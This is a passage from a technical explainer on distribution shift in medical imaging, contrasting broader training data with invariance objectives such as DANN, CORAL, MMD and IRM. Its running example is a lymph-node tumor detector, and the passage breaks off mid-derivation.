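# Training-data diversity and scale versus invariance objectives for robustness in deployment

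## Background: why deployed models meet unfamiliar data, and the two kinds of remedy

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples with known answers so that it can predict the answers for new inputs. The usual theory and testing methods assume that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, but in practice they often don't. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system that is trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2022) cites speech recognizers with a word error rate of 4% on American English and between 11% and 55% on Indian English, depending on the accent.

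Engineers can respond in two broad ways. They can broaden the training data to cover more conditions, or they can change the training objective so that the model's features stay the same across conditions. The two approaches can be combined, but they require different resources and fail for different reasons.

Some changes in conditions do little harm to a model's performance. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with realistic changes between training and test data, chosen because those changes made standard models perform much worse. It also lists datasets it excluded because performance barely changed, including one on recognizing objects from a car in different locations.

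### A tumor detector in a new hospital

The running example is one of the ten *WILDS* datasets. Surgeons often remove a breast cancer patient's sentinel lymph node, the armpit node where spreading cancer cells are most likely to appear. A laboratory slices the node, then stains and scans the slices, and a pathologist searches the images for tumor cells. In *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) released such slides from five Dutch medical centers. The stains differ in color between centers, and the slides were scanned on three scanner models.

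Koh and colleagues cut 50 of these slides, ten per hospital, into about 450,000 small square patches. The task is to predict whether the central part of a patch contains tumor. Three hospitals supply the training data and a fourth is used for tuning. The fifth is the test hospital, chosen because its patches look the most different from the rest. A model with ordinary training correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% of patches from the fifth hospital. Guessing would score 50%, since half of all patches contain tumor. Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied a good deal between training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

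*Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* (Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result outside the benchmark. A strong detector trained on slides from all five Dutch centers was tested at a hospital in Linköping, Sweden. Its AUC (the chance that a random tumor slide gets a higher score than a random healthy one) fell from 0.969 to 0.929. The confidence intervals overlap, so that drop alone is weak evidence. A second measure, the average share of metastases found at six fixed rates of false alarms, fell from 0.838 to 0.744. On nodes from a different armpit operation, which removes as many nodes as possible, the second measure was only 0.503, though with a very wide interval (0.201 to 0.911). Retraining with local slides raised that figure by 49%.

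A change of scanner can be enough to make a model perform worse. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* tested models that grade how abnormal cells look. On moderately abnormal tissue, the best color-image model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.71 to 0.39 when the images came from another manufacturer's scanner.

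### Source, target, domain and ordinary training

The *source* is the set of conditions that the labeled training data come from, in this case three hospitals. The *target* is the set of conditions in which people use the model, in this case the fifth hospital. A *domain* is a set of examples gathered under the same conditions, such as one hospital. How to divide data into domains depends on the application. Piratla notes that one could divide chest X-rays by the patient's age or sex, or by the hospital's location or scanning device.

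Ordinary training goes by the name *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label, $f$ for the model and $\ell$ for a loss that measures how wrong one prediction is. Given $n$ labeled examples, ERM looks for the model with the smallest average loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

With several source hospitals, empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools their slides and minimizes the average loss. This is well justified when training and deployment data share a distribution, because the average loss over a large sample is then close to the expected loss on new cases. This guarantee does not extend to a hospital with a different distribution.

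*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits the model into two parts, $f = w \circ \phi$. The part $\phi$ turns an image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Practitioners call a large network used as $\phi$ the *backbone*. *Pretraining* means first training the backbone on a large, general dataset, often without labels for the task at hand. *Fine-tuning* means continuing to train the pretrained model on data for the task.

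### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in the source and in the target:

$$P_S(x,y)\neq P_T(x,y)$$

A joint distribution $P(x, y)$ factors as $P(x)P(y\mid x)$ or as $P(y)P(x\mid y)$. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) defines the common kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

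In *covariate shift* the inputs change, so $P_S(x)\neq P_T(x)$, while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The new hospital's stain and scanner are an example because they change the colors of the images but not the diagnosis a given patch would get. Accuracy can still fall because, as Piratla explains, some input features have a stable relation to the label while others only happened to go along with it in the training data, and a model with limited data will use both. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a prostate cancer dataset made with a high-resolution scanner and mostly young patients. A model trained on it could learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk. Even without such a coincidence, a model is not guaranteed to predict well on kinds of image that were missing from its training set.

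In *label shift*, the class frequencies change, so $P_S(y)\neq P_T(y)$, while images within each class look the same. Litjens and colleagues report that the vast majority of sentinel nodes contain no metastasis. They oversampled the positive ones, and about 40% of slides in the first part of their collection have metastases. Koh and colleagues then balanced their patches so that half contain tumor. A detector trained on those patches will face far fewer tumors in routine work, and its scores will be too high. If one patch in 50 contains tumor at the new hospital, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.9 that was accurate under the balanced data should drop to about 0.16. This correction is easy for someone who knows the new frequency, but otherwise it is guesswork. Frequencies can differ widely between sites. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* covers one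 dataset with 27 malignant cases out of 103, another with 36 out of 78 and a third with 447 out of 449.

In *concept shift*, the relation between input and label changes, so $P_S(y\mid x)\neq P_T(y\mid x)$, even if the images are identical. Pathologists, for example, have a separate category for isolated tumor cells, which are single cells or clusters no larger than 0.2 mm. Jarkman and colleagues excluded slides where these were the only tumor cells, partly because their clinical meaning is disputed. If the source hospitals label a patch with such cells healthy and the new hospital wants it flagged, the same image has two correct labels. No amount of unlabeled data from the new hospital would reveal the disagreement. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or re-annotating some of the data.

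These kinds of shift are less distinct than their formulas make them look. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) points out that the choice between covariate shift and label shift depends mostly on whether we assume that the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Castro and colleagues propose testing this by asking whether editing the image would have changed the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, so the disease causes the image, whereas an outline drawn by eye would change, so the image causes the label. The lymph node labels fall in between, because the annotators drew outlines on the images but also consulted a second chemical stain that makes tumor cells easy to see.

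A real deployment can involve all three at once. In Linköping the scanners were new, and the second test also involved a different operation. Identifying which are present still matters, because a method that handles new colors well may not help with new class frequencies, or may make their effects worse.

### Which data a method may use, and when

Researchers group methods for handling distribution shift by the data each method can use. In the three settings below, no labeled data from the target domain is available.

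| Setting | Data during training | Data after training | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Labeled data from several source domains | None | The developer ships one fixed detector to every hospital |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) | Labeled source data and unlabeled target data | None | The new hospital sends unlabeled slides, and the developer trains a detector for it |
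| Test-time adaptation | Source data only | Unlabeled target inputs, as they arrive | The installed detector adjusts itself to the slides it processes |

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is realistic for pathology. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) observes that hospitals accumulate unlabeled slides in normal operation, while labels require slow, careful work by expert pathologists. The researchers were able to add 600,030 unlabeled patches from the fifth hospital alone. But the developer needs a hospital's slides before training, so each new site requires a separate round of training.

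Test-time adaptation removes that requirement. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) argue for it because a developer may be unable to share the source data for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit, and because the model has to keep making predictions before anyone can collect and annotate new data. Their method needs only the trained model and the incoming inputs. Other versions add an extra task during the original training to prepare the model for adaptation. Xiao and Snoek also describe an intermediate setting, source-free adaptation, which adapts the finished model to a whole batch of target data before use. A model that adapts during use is no longer quite the model that was validated.

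If labels from the target do exist, the simplest course is to train on them, as Jarkman and colleagues did in Linköping.

### The case for each remedy

The three training hospitals use different stains, but tumor cells have much the same shape in all of them. An invariance objective adds a penalty to the training loss when the features differ between hospitals, which should push the backbone toward cell shape and away from color. If this works, the detector will also handle stains that weren't in its training data. The method is appealing because the developer already has the slides, each marked with its hospital's name, and pathologists don't have to label anything more. A developer who can't get data from future customers may see it as the only alternative to hoping that the detector works on their slides.

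The weak point is the assumption that some regularity holds across both the training domains and the new one, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state one has to make without data from the test domain. Methods differ in which regularity they assume. Three hospitals are also a small sample for inferring how hospitals vary in general. Castro and colleagues warn that domain adaptation, including methods that extract features common to all domains, can fail or even do harm when class frequencies change.

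The argument for broader data is simpler. Piratla argues that with more domains in the training set, a new domain lies closer to its nearest neighbor among them. A detector trained on data from a hundred hospitals may handle an unusual stain that would be a problem for one trained on data from three. Developers can broaden the data by pretraining on a huge general collection or by gathering labeled slides under the conditions where the detector will work, and neither approach requires a theory of what stays constant across domains.

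Some evidence from pathology supports this. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* describes a model for outlining tumors, built on more than 20,000 slides from over 4,000 patients with four types of cancer. On outside collections of surgical specimens removed in one piece, its average Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap with the reference outline, stayed above 80%. The general model also did as well as models specialized in a single cancer type. It therefore avoided a problem Piratla warns about, that a model meant for every domain may lose accuracy because fewer features are useful everywhere.

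Broad training data has limits too. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports on a pretrained model fine-tuned to detect a lung cancer biomarker. Its AUC was nearly the same on three scanners (0.870, 0.877 and 0.884), but at one outside hospital it was 0.772. That last figure is rough because it comes from only 95 slides, but it fits with the fact that hospitals differ in more than their scanners. The Linköping detector was trained on data from five centers, with artificial variation in color and contrast, and still needed local slides. Data also cost money, especially when experts have to label them.

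### When errors do harm and labels don't arrive

In many commercial systems, the team would soon discover a poor choice between these remedies by comparing predictions with outcomes, and would then retrain the model. The owners of a tumor detector have much less information to help them detect such a mistake.

A missed metastasis can mean that a patient goes without treatment she needs, because the pathologist's findings in the sentinel node help decide whether she has more nodes removed or gets radiotherapy. Litjens and colleagues give a five-year survival rate of 99% for breast cancer that has stayed local, 85% when it has reached the lymph nodes and 26% when it has spread to distant parts of the body.

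Feedback is slow, and the worst errors may get none. Pathologists can overlook small metastases. Some escape even in the Netherlands, where a slide that looks clean must be examined again with another stain. If the detector and the pathologist both miss one, the slide is recorded as a correct negative. The cancer may come back years later, and by then nobody is likely to trace it to a patch on an old slide. A pathologist who checks a false alarm will see the mistake at once, so false alarms are overrepresented among the errors people notice.

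The shift can also go unnoticed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated changes in image quality and in patients' other illnesses, and found considerable drops in performance. Hospitals may not routinely record either factor once a system is in use, so the change might show up only in the images. Someone choosing between buying more data and adding an invariance objective therefore can't count on trying one and waiting for complaints, and needs most of the evidence before the detector is deployed.

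## Measuring the performance gap and finding its cause

The most useful evidence to get before deployment is a small random sample of target cases with correct labels. Many teams monitor only the inputs, which is easier, because labels come late or never. But detecting a change in the inputs doesn't show how it affects the model, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out.

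### Labeling an audit sample

Suppose a pathologist at the new hospital labels 200 randomly drawn patches and the tumor detector gets 164 of them right, which is 82%. The standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times 0.18}{200}}\approx 0.027$$

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about ±5 points, from 77% to 87%. If the detector scored 93% on a large held-out sample from the source hospitals, the gap is 11 points, and probably somewhere between 6 and 16. That is enough to establish that there is a problem, though not enough to choose between two models that differ by three points.

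This formula understates the uncertainty in small samples. In simulations with 100 examples in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval of zero width. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score interval, which standard statistics software can compute. The Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and 76% to 87% for 164 out of 200.

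A sample of 200 patches can also contain much less information than 200 independent patches would, because predictions on patches from the same slide tend to be right or wrong together. With 20 patches from each of ten slides, and a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes on the same slide, the interval grows from ±5 points to about ±12. Taking one patch from each of 200 patients avoids this.

Rare classes are a bigger problem for a safety-relevant system. Sensitivity, the share of tumor patches that the detector flags, depends only on the patches with tumor. If there are 40 of those and the detector flags 36, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 77% to 96%. If only one patch in 50 contains tumor, a random sample of 200 will have about four, too few to estimate sensitivity well. The hospital then needs to draw a second sample from patients with known metastases and analyze it separately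 from the random one.

### Finding the ceiling

Some targets are harder than the source for any model, so part of an 11-point gap may have nothing to do with the training data. To find out, one can train a model with target labels and use its accuracy on the target as the ceiling.

Koh and colleagues explain this with a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. A model trained on European fields had an accuracy of 49.6% on the test fields, which were mostly outside Europe. When the training data included some images from the test regions, accuracy was 63.3%. Correcting for the shift could therefore recover up to about 14 points, and the remaining errors have other causes. Mixed training may slightly underestimate the achievable accuracy, because the model has to fit both sets of regions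 at once, but it needs far fewer labels from the test regions than training on those regions alone.

Sometimes accuracy is already as high as it can get. Koh and colleagues also studied predictions of whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police was carrying a weapon. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training on the groups and places with the worst results didn't reduce the differences. They suspect that the records for those groups and places are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. Neither more data of the same kind nor an invariance objective would fix that.

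Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measure the distance to the ceiling as *relative regret*, which is the model's target error divided by the lowest target error the same type of model can reach, minus one. If the ceiling for the detector with 82% accuracy is 90%, its relative regret is 18/10 − 1, or 80%. With a ceiling of 83%, it would be only 6%.

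Few teams have enough target labels to train a proper ceiling model. Fine-tuning on part of the audit sample and testing on the rest gives a rough lower bound on that ceiling. Having two pathologists label the same patches also helps, since a model is unlikely to agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

### Splitting the drop into its parts

If there is a real gap below the ceiling, the first thing to rule out is a plain fault, such as an export program that resizes the images. Leest and colleagues separate faults in the data pipeline from changes in the population, because both can produce the same shift in the inputs. In their experiments with simulated faults, this separation generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would improve it.

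The next question is how much of the drop comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between input and label. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) answer it in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* by comparing the two relations only on inputs that are common in both places. Write $R_S(x)$ for the model's expected loss on input $x$ if labels follow the source relation, and $R_T(x)$ if they follow the target relation. Let $E_S$ and $E_T$ be averages over source and target inputs, and $E_C$ an average over a shared distribution with density proportional to

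$$\frac{P_S(x)P_T(x)}{P_S(x)+P_T(x)}$$

which is large only where both densities are large. The rise in loss, $E_T[R_T]-E_S[R_S]$, is then the sum of three parts:

$$\underbrace{E_C[R_S]-E_S[R_S]}_{\text{harder mix}}+\underbrace{E_C[R_T]-E_C[R_S]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{E_T[R_T]-E_C[R_T]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

Nobody has a sample from the shared distribution, so the method approximates one by reweighting:

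1. Compute the model's average loss on held-out source examples and on labeled target examples.
2. Train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Let $\pi(x)$ be its probability that $x$ comes from the target, given equal numbers of each. (There is a correction for unequal numbers.)
3. Weight each source example by $\pi(x)$ and each target example by $1-\pi(x)$. Inputs that clearly belong to one side now count for almost nothing.
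4. Compute the two weighted average losses and take the differences in the formula.

Suppose half the source patches have a pale stain and half a medium one, while at the new hospital half are medium and half dark. In the source, the detector's error is 4% on pale patches and 10% on medium ones, or 7% overall. At the new hospital, it is 12% on medium patches and 24% on dark ones, or 18% overall. Only medium patches appear in both places. The harder mix accounts for 3 points of the rise (from 7% to 10%), the changed relation for 2 (from 10% to 12%) and the unfamiliar dark patches for 6 (from 12% to 18%).

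Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a job. They constructed shifts with known causes and checked whether the matching remedy worked:

| Training data | Harder mix | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education; used in Maryland | 0.8 points | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education as an input | 61% to 70% |
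| Only people aged 25 or under; used on everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Add people of all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under; used on everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

The split between inputs and relation was correct each time, but the split between a harder mix and unfamiliar inputs is less reliable. In the last row, most of the drop came from unfamiliar inputs, which would suggest collecting data, but reweighting was enough. Cai and colleagues themselves call the second split somewhat arbitrary.

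The method also works on a network's features instead of raw inputs. For a model that classifies land use in satellite images, trained in the ordinary way, changed features caused 7.4 points of the drop and a changed relation between features and label caused almost none. Cai and colleagues then examined a model trained with DANN, a feature alignment method that makes source and target features hard to tell apart. Changed features now caused 1.7 points of the drop, but a changed relation caused 5.3, and the model did no better on the target.

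The decomposition has limits that matter for a tumor detector. It needs target labels, and 200 would be too few to distinguish a two-point effect, like the one in the stain example, from noise. It applies to average losses, so it can't directly explain a fall in an F1 score. It also needs the source and target data to overlap. If every image from a new scanner can be recognized as coming from that scanner, the shared distribution is empty, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed relation is then ill-defined. Methods that swap models between datasets have a related weakness. According to *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), a model's errors on inputs far from its training data can look like a changed relation even when the relation is the same.

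A more direct test for images, which doesn't depend on overlap, is to have pathologists at the new hospital relabel some of the source patches. Where they consistently disagree with the original labels, the relation between image and label has changed.

### How often the relation changes

Liu and colleagues applied the decomposition to five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic. They trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations and looked at shifts between places and over time. Among 169 source-target pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, concept shift was the main cause in at least 80%. (Their introduction gives 80%, and their results section says that 87.2% of the pairs owe more than half of the drop to it.)

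A model that predicts whether a taxi ride will last more than half an hour lost 16.1 points between New York and Bogotá, all of it because of concept shift. A model that predicts who has public health insurance lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, with only 13% of the loss due to concept shift. When concept shift caused most of the loss, a model's source accuracy also predicted its target accuracy poorly.

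Much of this "concept shift" probably comes from missing variables. A model trained on Californian data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish. When Liu and colleagues added English proficiency as an input, the drop shrank to 2.1 points. Adding the same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota, so which input helps depends on the target.

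*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised 2025), an enlarged version of the study, covers eight datasets and 45 methods. Concept shift was again the most common kind of shift, and algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

These proportions may not hold for images. Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer there, because people usually assign labels by looking at the same image the model gets, whereas a census record leaves out much of what determines income. Medicine may lie in between. Koh and colleagues note that many medical shifts come from changes in clinical procedures or in the definition of the label.

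### Estimating class frequencies from predictions

A team can measure a change in the inputs from unlabeled data alone. It can also estimate the new class frequencies from that data if it makes a strong assumption. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), Lipton, Wang and Smola call their method for this *black-box shift estimation* because it uses only a model's predictions. Epidemiologists had a version of the method by 1966.

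Suppose that on held-out source patches the detector flags 90% of those with tumor and 10% of those without. If a share $q$ of the new hospital's patches contains tumor, the detector should flag a share $0.9q+0.1(1-q)$ of all patches. Suppose it flags 26%. Solving for $q$ gives

$$q=\frac{0.26-0.1}{0.9-0.1}=0.20$$

With more classes, a confusion matrix replaces the two rates. It records how often the model predicts each class for each true class, and solving for $q$ means inverting it. The team can then rescale the scores by Bayes' rule or retrain with each class weighted by its new frequency.

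The model doesn't have to be accurate, but a weak one makes the estimate noisy. Dividing by 0.8 magnifies the sampling error slightly, and a weaker model has a smaller divisor, which magnifies it more. With 1,000 unlabeled patches, the estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about ±3 points. For a detector that flags 60% of tumor patches and 40% of healthy ones, the divisor would be 0.2 and the margin about ±15 points.

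The strong assumption is that images within each class look the same as before, so that the rates of 0.9 and 0.1 still hold. The method also requires every class in the target to occur in the source. Lipton and colleagues simulated their shifts by changing class frequencies in standard image collections, which leaves the images within each class the same, but the assumption may not hold at a new hospital. If the hospital's stain makes healthy tissue look a little more like tumor and the false-positive rate rises to 0.2, then 26% flagged means a prevalence of 9%. If the false-positive rate rises to 0.26, the same 26% would be consistent with no tumors at all. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes the same confusion between changes in prevalence and changes in image appearance.

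As a check, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source images to the estimated class frequencies and comparing their features with those of the target images. If only the frequencies have changed, the two sets of features should match up to sampling error. With a new scanner they probably won't, and counting the tumors in the audit sample is then a better way to estimate the frequencies.

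### From diagnosis to remedy

| Finding | What to try first |
|---|---|
| A model trained with target labels does no better | Better inputs or cleaner labels, or a narrower use of the system |
| Only the class frequencies have changed | Rescaled scores or new thresholds |
| The target has more of the inputs that were already hard | Reweighting the source data |
| The target has inputs that were rare or missing in the source | Labeled examples of them, a more broadly pretrained model, or an invariance objective |
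| The relation between input and label has changed | Target labels, a missing input variable, or an agreed definition of the label |

Only one row lists an invariance objective, because making features alike across hospitals can't help if the hospitals label the same image differently. For tabular data like that of Liu and colleagues, an invariance objective would usually address the wrong problem.

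Without labels, a team can't tell whether it is in the last row. If two hospitals have identical slides and differ only in how they label isolated tumor cells, any statistic computed from unlabeled slides has the same distribution at both, so no test based on it can tell them apart. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that, for an arbitrary classifier, target accuracy can be estimated from labeled source data and unlabeled target data only if assumptions about the shift already determine how target inputs relate to labels.

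Labels reveal such a disagreement only if they follow the new hospital's definition. If the developer's own pathologists label the audit sample, they will probably apply the source definition, and the detector will look better than it is.

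## Judging an invariance objective: how it works and where it must fail

Suppose the audit shows that most of the gap comes from unfamiliar inputs, such as a darker stain, and that the two hospitals agree on the labels. An invariance objective is then worth considering. For feature alignment, *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives the general form as

$$L_S(w\circ\phi)+\alpha\,D(\phi)$$

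where $L_S$ is the average loss on labeled source data and $D$ measures how much the features from the backbone $\phi$ differ between domains. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much source accuracy the developer gives up to make the features more alike. With $\alpha=0$, this is ordinary training (ERM).

### Three ways to make features match

DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, measures the difference with a second classifier $c$. This classifier receives the features and predicts which domain they came from. If $\ell_c(x)$ is its loss on input $x$, the full objective is

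$$\min_{\phi,w}\;\max_{c}\;\; L_S(w\circ\phi)-\alpha\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\ell_c(x_i)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in T}\ell_c(x_j)\right]$$

for $n$ source and $m$ target examples. One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the features of a batch of labeled source patches and a batch of unlabeled target patches.
2. Compute the label loss on the source batch and the domain loss on both batches.
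3. Adjust $w$ to reduce the label loss and $c$ to reduce the domain loss.
4. Adjust $\phi$ to reduce the label loss and to increase the domain loss.

Ganin and colleagues implement the last step with a *gradient reversal layer* between the backbone and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass, so standard software can train the network.

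A developer can check whether the features match across domains by training a new classifier to tell the domains apart. If its error on held-out examples is $\epsilon$, the *proxy distance* between the domains is $2(1-2\epsilon)$. This distance is 2 if the classifier is always right and 0 if it does no better than chance.

CORAL (correlation alignment) needs no second classifier. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare the covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$ of the $k$ features in the two domains:

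$$D_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4k^2}\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2$$

The norm adds up the squared differences between corresponding entries. Each training step computes both matrices from a source batch and a target batch, adds $\alpha$ times the penalty to the label loss, and adjusts $\phi$ and $w$ to reduce the total. Without the label loss, the network could map every image to the same point, which would make the penalty zero and the features useless. Sun and Saenko chose $\alpha$ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. When they set $\alpha$ to zero, the covariance distance became at least 100 times larger, so ordinary fine-tuning on source data seems to move the features of the two domains further apart.

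Covariances measure how features spread around their averages, but not the averages themselves. If a feature averages 0 at one hospital and 5 at another, with the same variance, the penalty above is zero. The versions that Koh and colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues use therefore also penalize differences in the means. Two distributions with the same means and covariances can still differ in shape, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges.

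*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough data. It relies on a similarity function $k$, for example one that is 1 for identical features and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If $s$ and $s'$ are the features of two random source examples, and $t$ and $t'$ those of two random target examples, then

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(s,s')]+E[k(t,t')]-2E[k(s,t)]$$

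When the distributions are the same, a source example is on average as similar to a target example as to another source example, so the terms cancel. The training step is the same as for CORAL, except that this penalty replaces the covariance distance. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) applies MMD to the last three layers of an image network because their features are the most specific to the training task.

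All three methods also work without target data, if the developer penalizes differences among the source hospitals instead.

### One predictor for every domain

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) lets the distribution of features differ between domains. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, require instead that one predictor be the best possible in every training domain. Writing $R_e$ for the average loss in domain $e$, they solve

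$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

This is hard to solve directly because every constraint contains its own optimization problem. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\phi$ output the final score and tests whether multiplying all scores by some number $v$ would reduce the loss in any one domain:

$$\sum_e\left[R_e(\phi)+\alpha\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial v}R_e(v\cdot\phi)\Big|_{v=1}\right)^2\right]$$

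Each training step takes two batches from each domain, computes the derivative on each batch, and multiplies the two results to get an unbiased estimate of the squared derivative. It then adds the penalties to the ordinary loss and updates $\phi$.

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM on handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a model that predicts from shape alone can be right at most 75% of the time. They also colored each image red or green. Color agrees with the label for 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

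A model that uses only color would learn from the pooled data to be 85% confident, which is too confident for the first domain and not confident enough for the second. The two derivatives are about 0.087 and −0.087, and the penalty is about 0.015. A model that uses only shape has no penalty, because shape justifies 75% confidence in both domains. But its ordinary loss, summed over the two domains, is 0.28 higher than the color model's, so its total is lower only when $\alpha$ is above about 19.

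Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and a model given only grayscale images reached 73.0% in the test domain. Feature alignment wouldn't penalize a model that uses only color, because about half the images are red in every domain, so the distribution of the color feature already matches across domains.

### The bound behind feature alignment

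The theoretical case for feature alignment is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed in papers from 2006 to 2010. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the source and target error rates of a model $h$ with two possible outputs. Let the divergence $d$ be the largest difference, over all pairs of models under consideration, between how often the two disagree in the source and in the target. Finally, let $h^*$ be the single model with the lowest sum of source and target errors, and call that sum $\lambda$. Then

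$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+d+\lambda$$

The proof is short. Wherever $h$ is wrong in the target, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in the target. That rate is at most $d$ higher than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound. (With finite samples there is one more term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

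The developer can estimate the first term from the source labels and the second from unlabeled images from both hospitals. Feature alignment reduces both terms. The third term, $\lambda$, depends on target labels, which the developer doesn't have, and the usual argument assumes that it is small. But when the models work on features instead of raw images, $\lambda$ also depends on the features, so training can increase $\lambda$ while the training loss goes down.

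*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case where this happens. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are labeled positive above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are labeled positive below 1½. A model that predicts "positive" between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either domain, so $\lambda=0$.

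Now suppose the backbone adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. This spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so their features match perfectly. But the positive cases are in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any prediction at a given point is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so a model's two error rates sum to 1, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1. A model with no source errors is wrong about every target case.

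The penalty depends only on where the features are, so it can be just as low for this matching as for the correct one. A complete swap is probably rare, since pretrained features already place similar images close together, but a partial swap can still do a lot of harm. In the satellite-image result of Cai and colleagues, DANN made the features more alike but didn't improve target accuracy, which looks like a partial swap.

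### When class frequencies differ

Wrong-class matching is a risk. If the class frequencies differ between source and target, though, perfect feature alignment guarantees errors.

Suppose that 50% of source patches and 10% of target patches contain tumor, and that the features match exactly. The same predictor then flags the same share $r$ of patches in both places. In any domain, the share flagged minus the share with tumor equals the rate of false alarms minus the rate of misses. The error rate is the sum of those two rates, so it can't be smaller than the size of their difference:

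$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;|r-0.5|+|r-0.1|\;\ge\;0.4$$

If the detector is perfect in the source, it also flags half of all patches in the target. Only a tenth of the target patches have tumor, so at least 40% of all target patches are false alarms. An ordinary detector that errs on 5% of the patches in each class would have a 5% error rate at both hospitals if only the class frequencies differed.

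Partial matching lowers the minimum error only in proportion to the remaining mismatch. If the two feature distributions differ by a total variation distance of $\delta$ (the largest possible difference in the probability of any event), the shares flagged can differ by at most $\delta$, so the errors still sum to at least $0.4-\delta$.

Zhao and colleagues prove a related bound using the Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, another measure of the difference between distributions. With $Y$ for the labels and $Z$ for the features, and as long as the labels differ at least as much as the features do,

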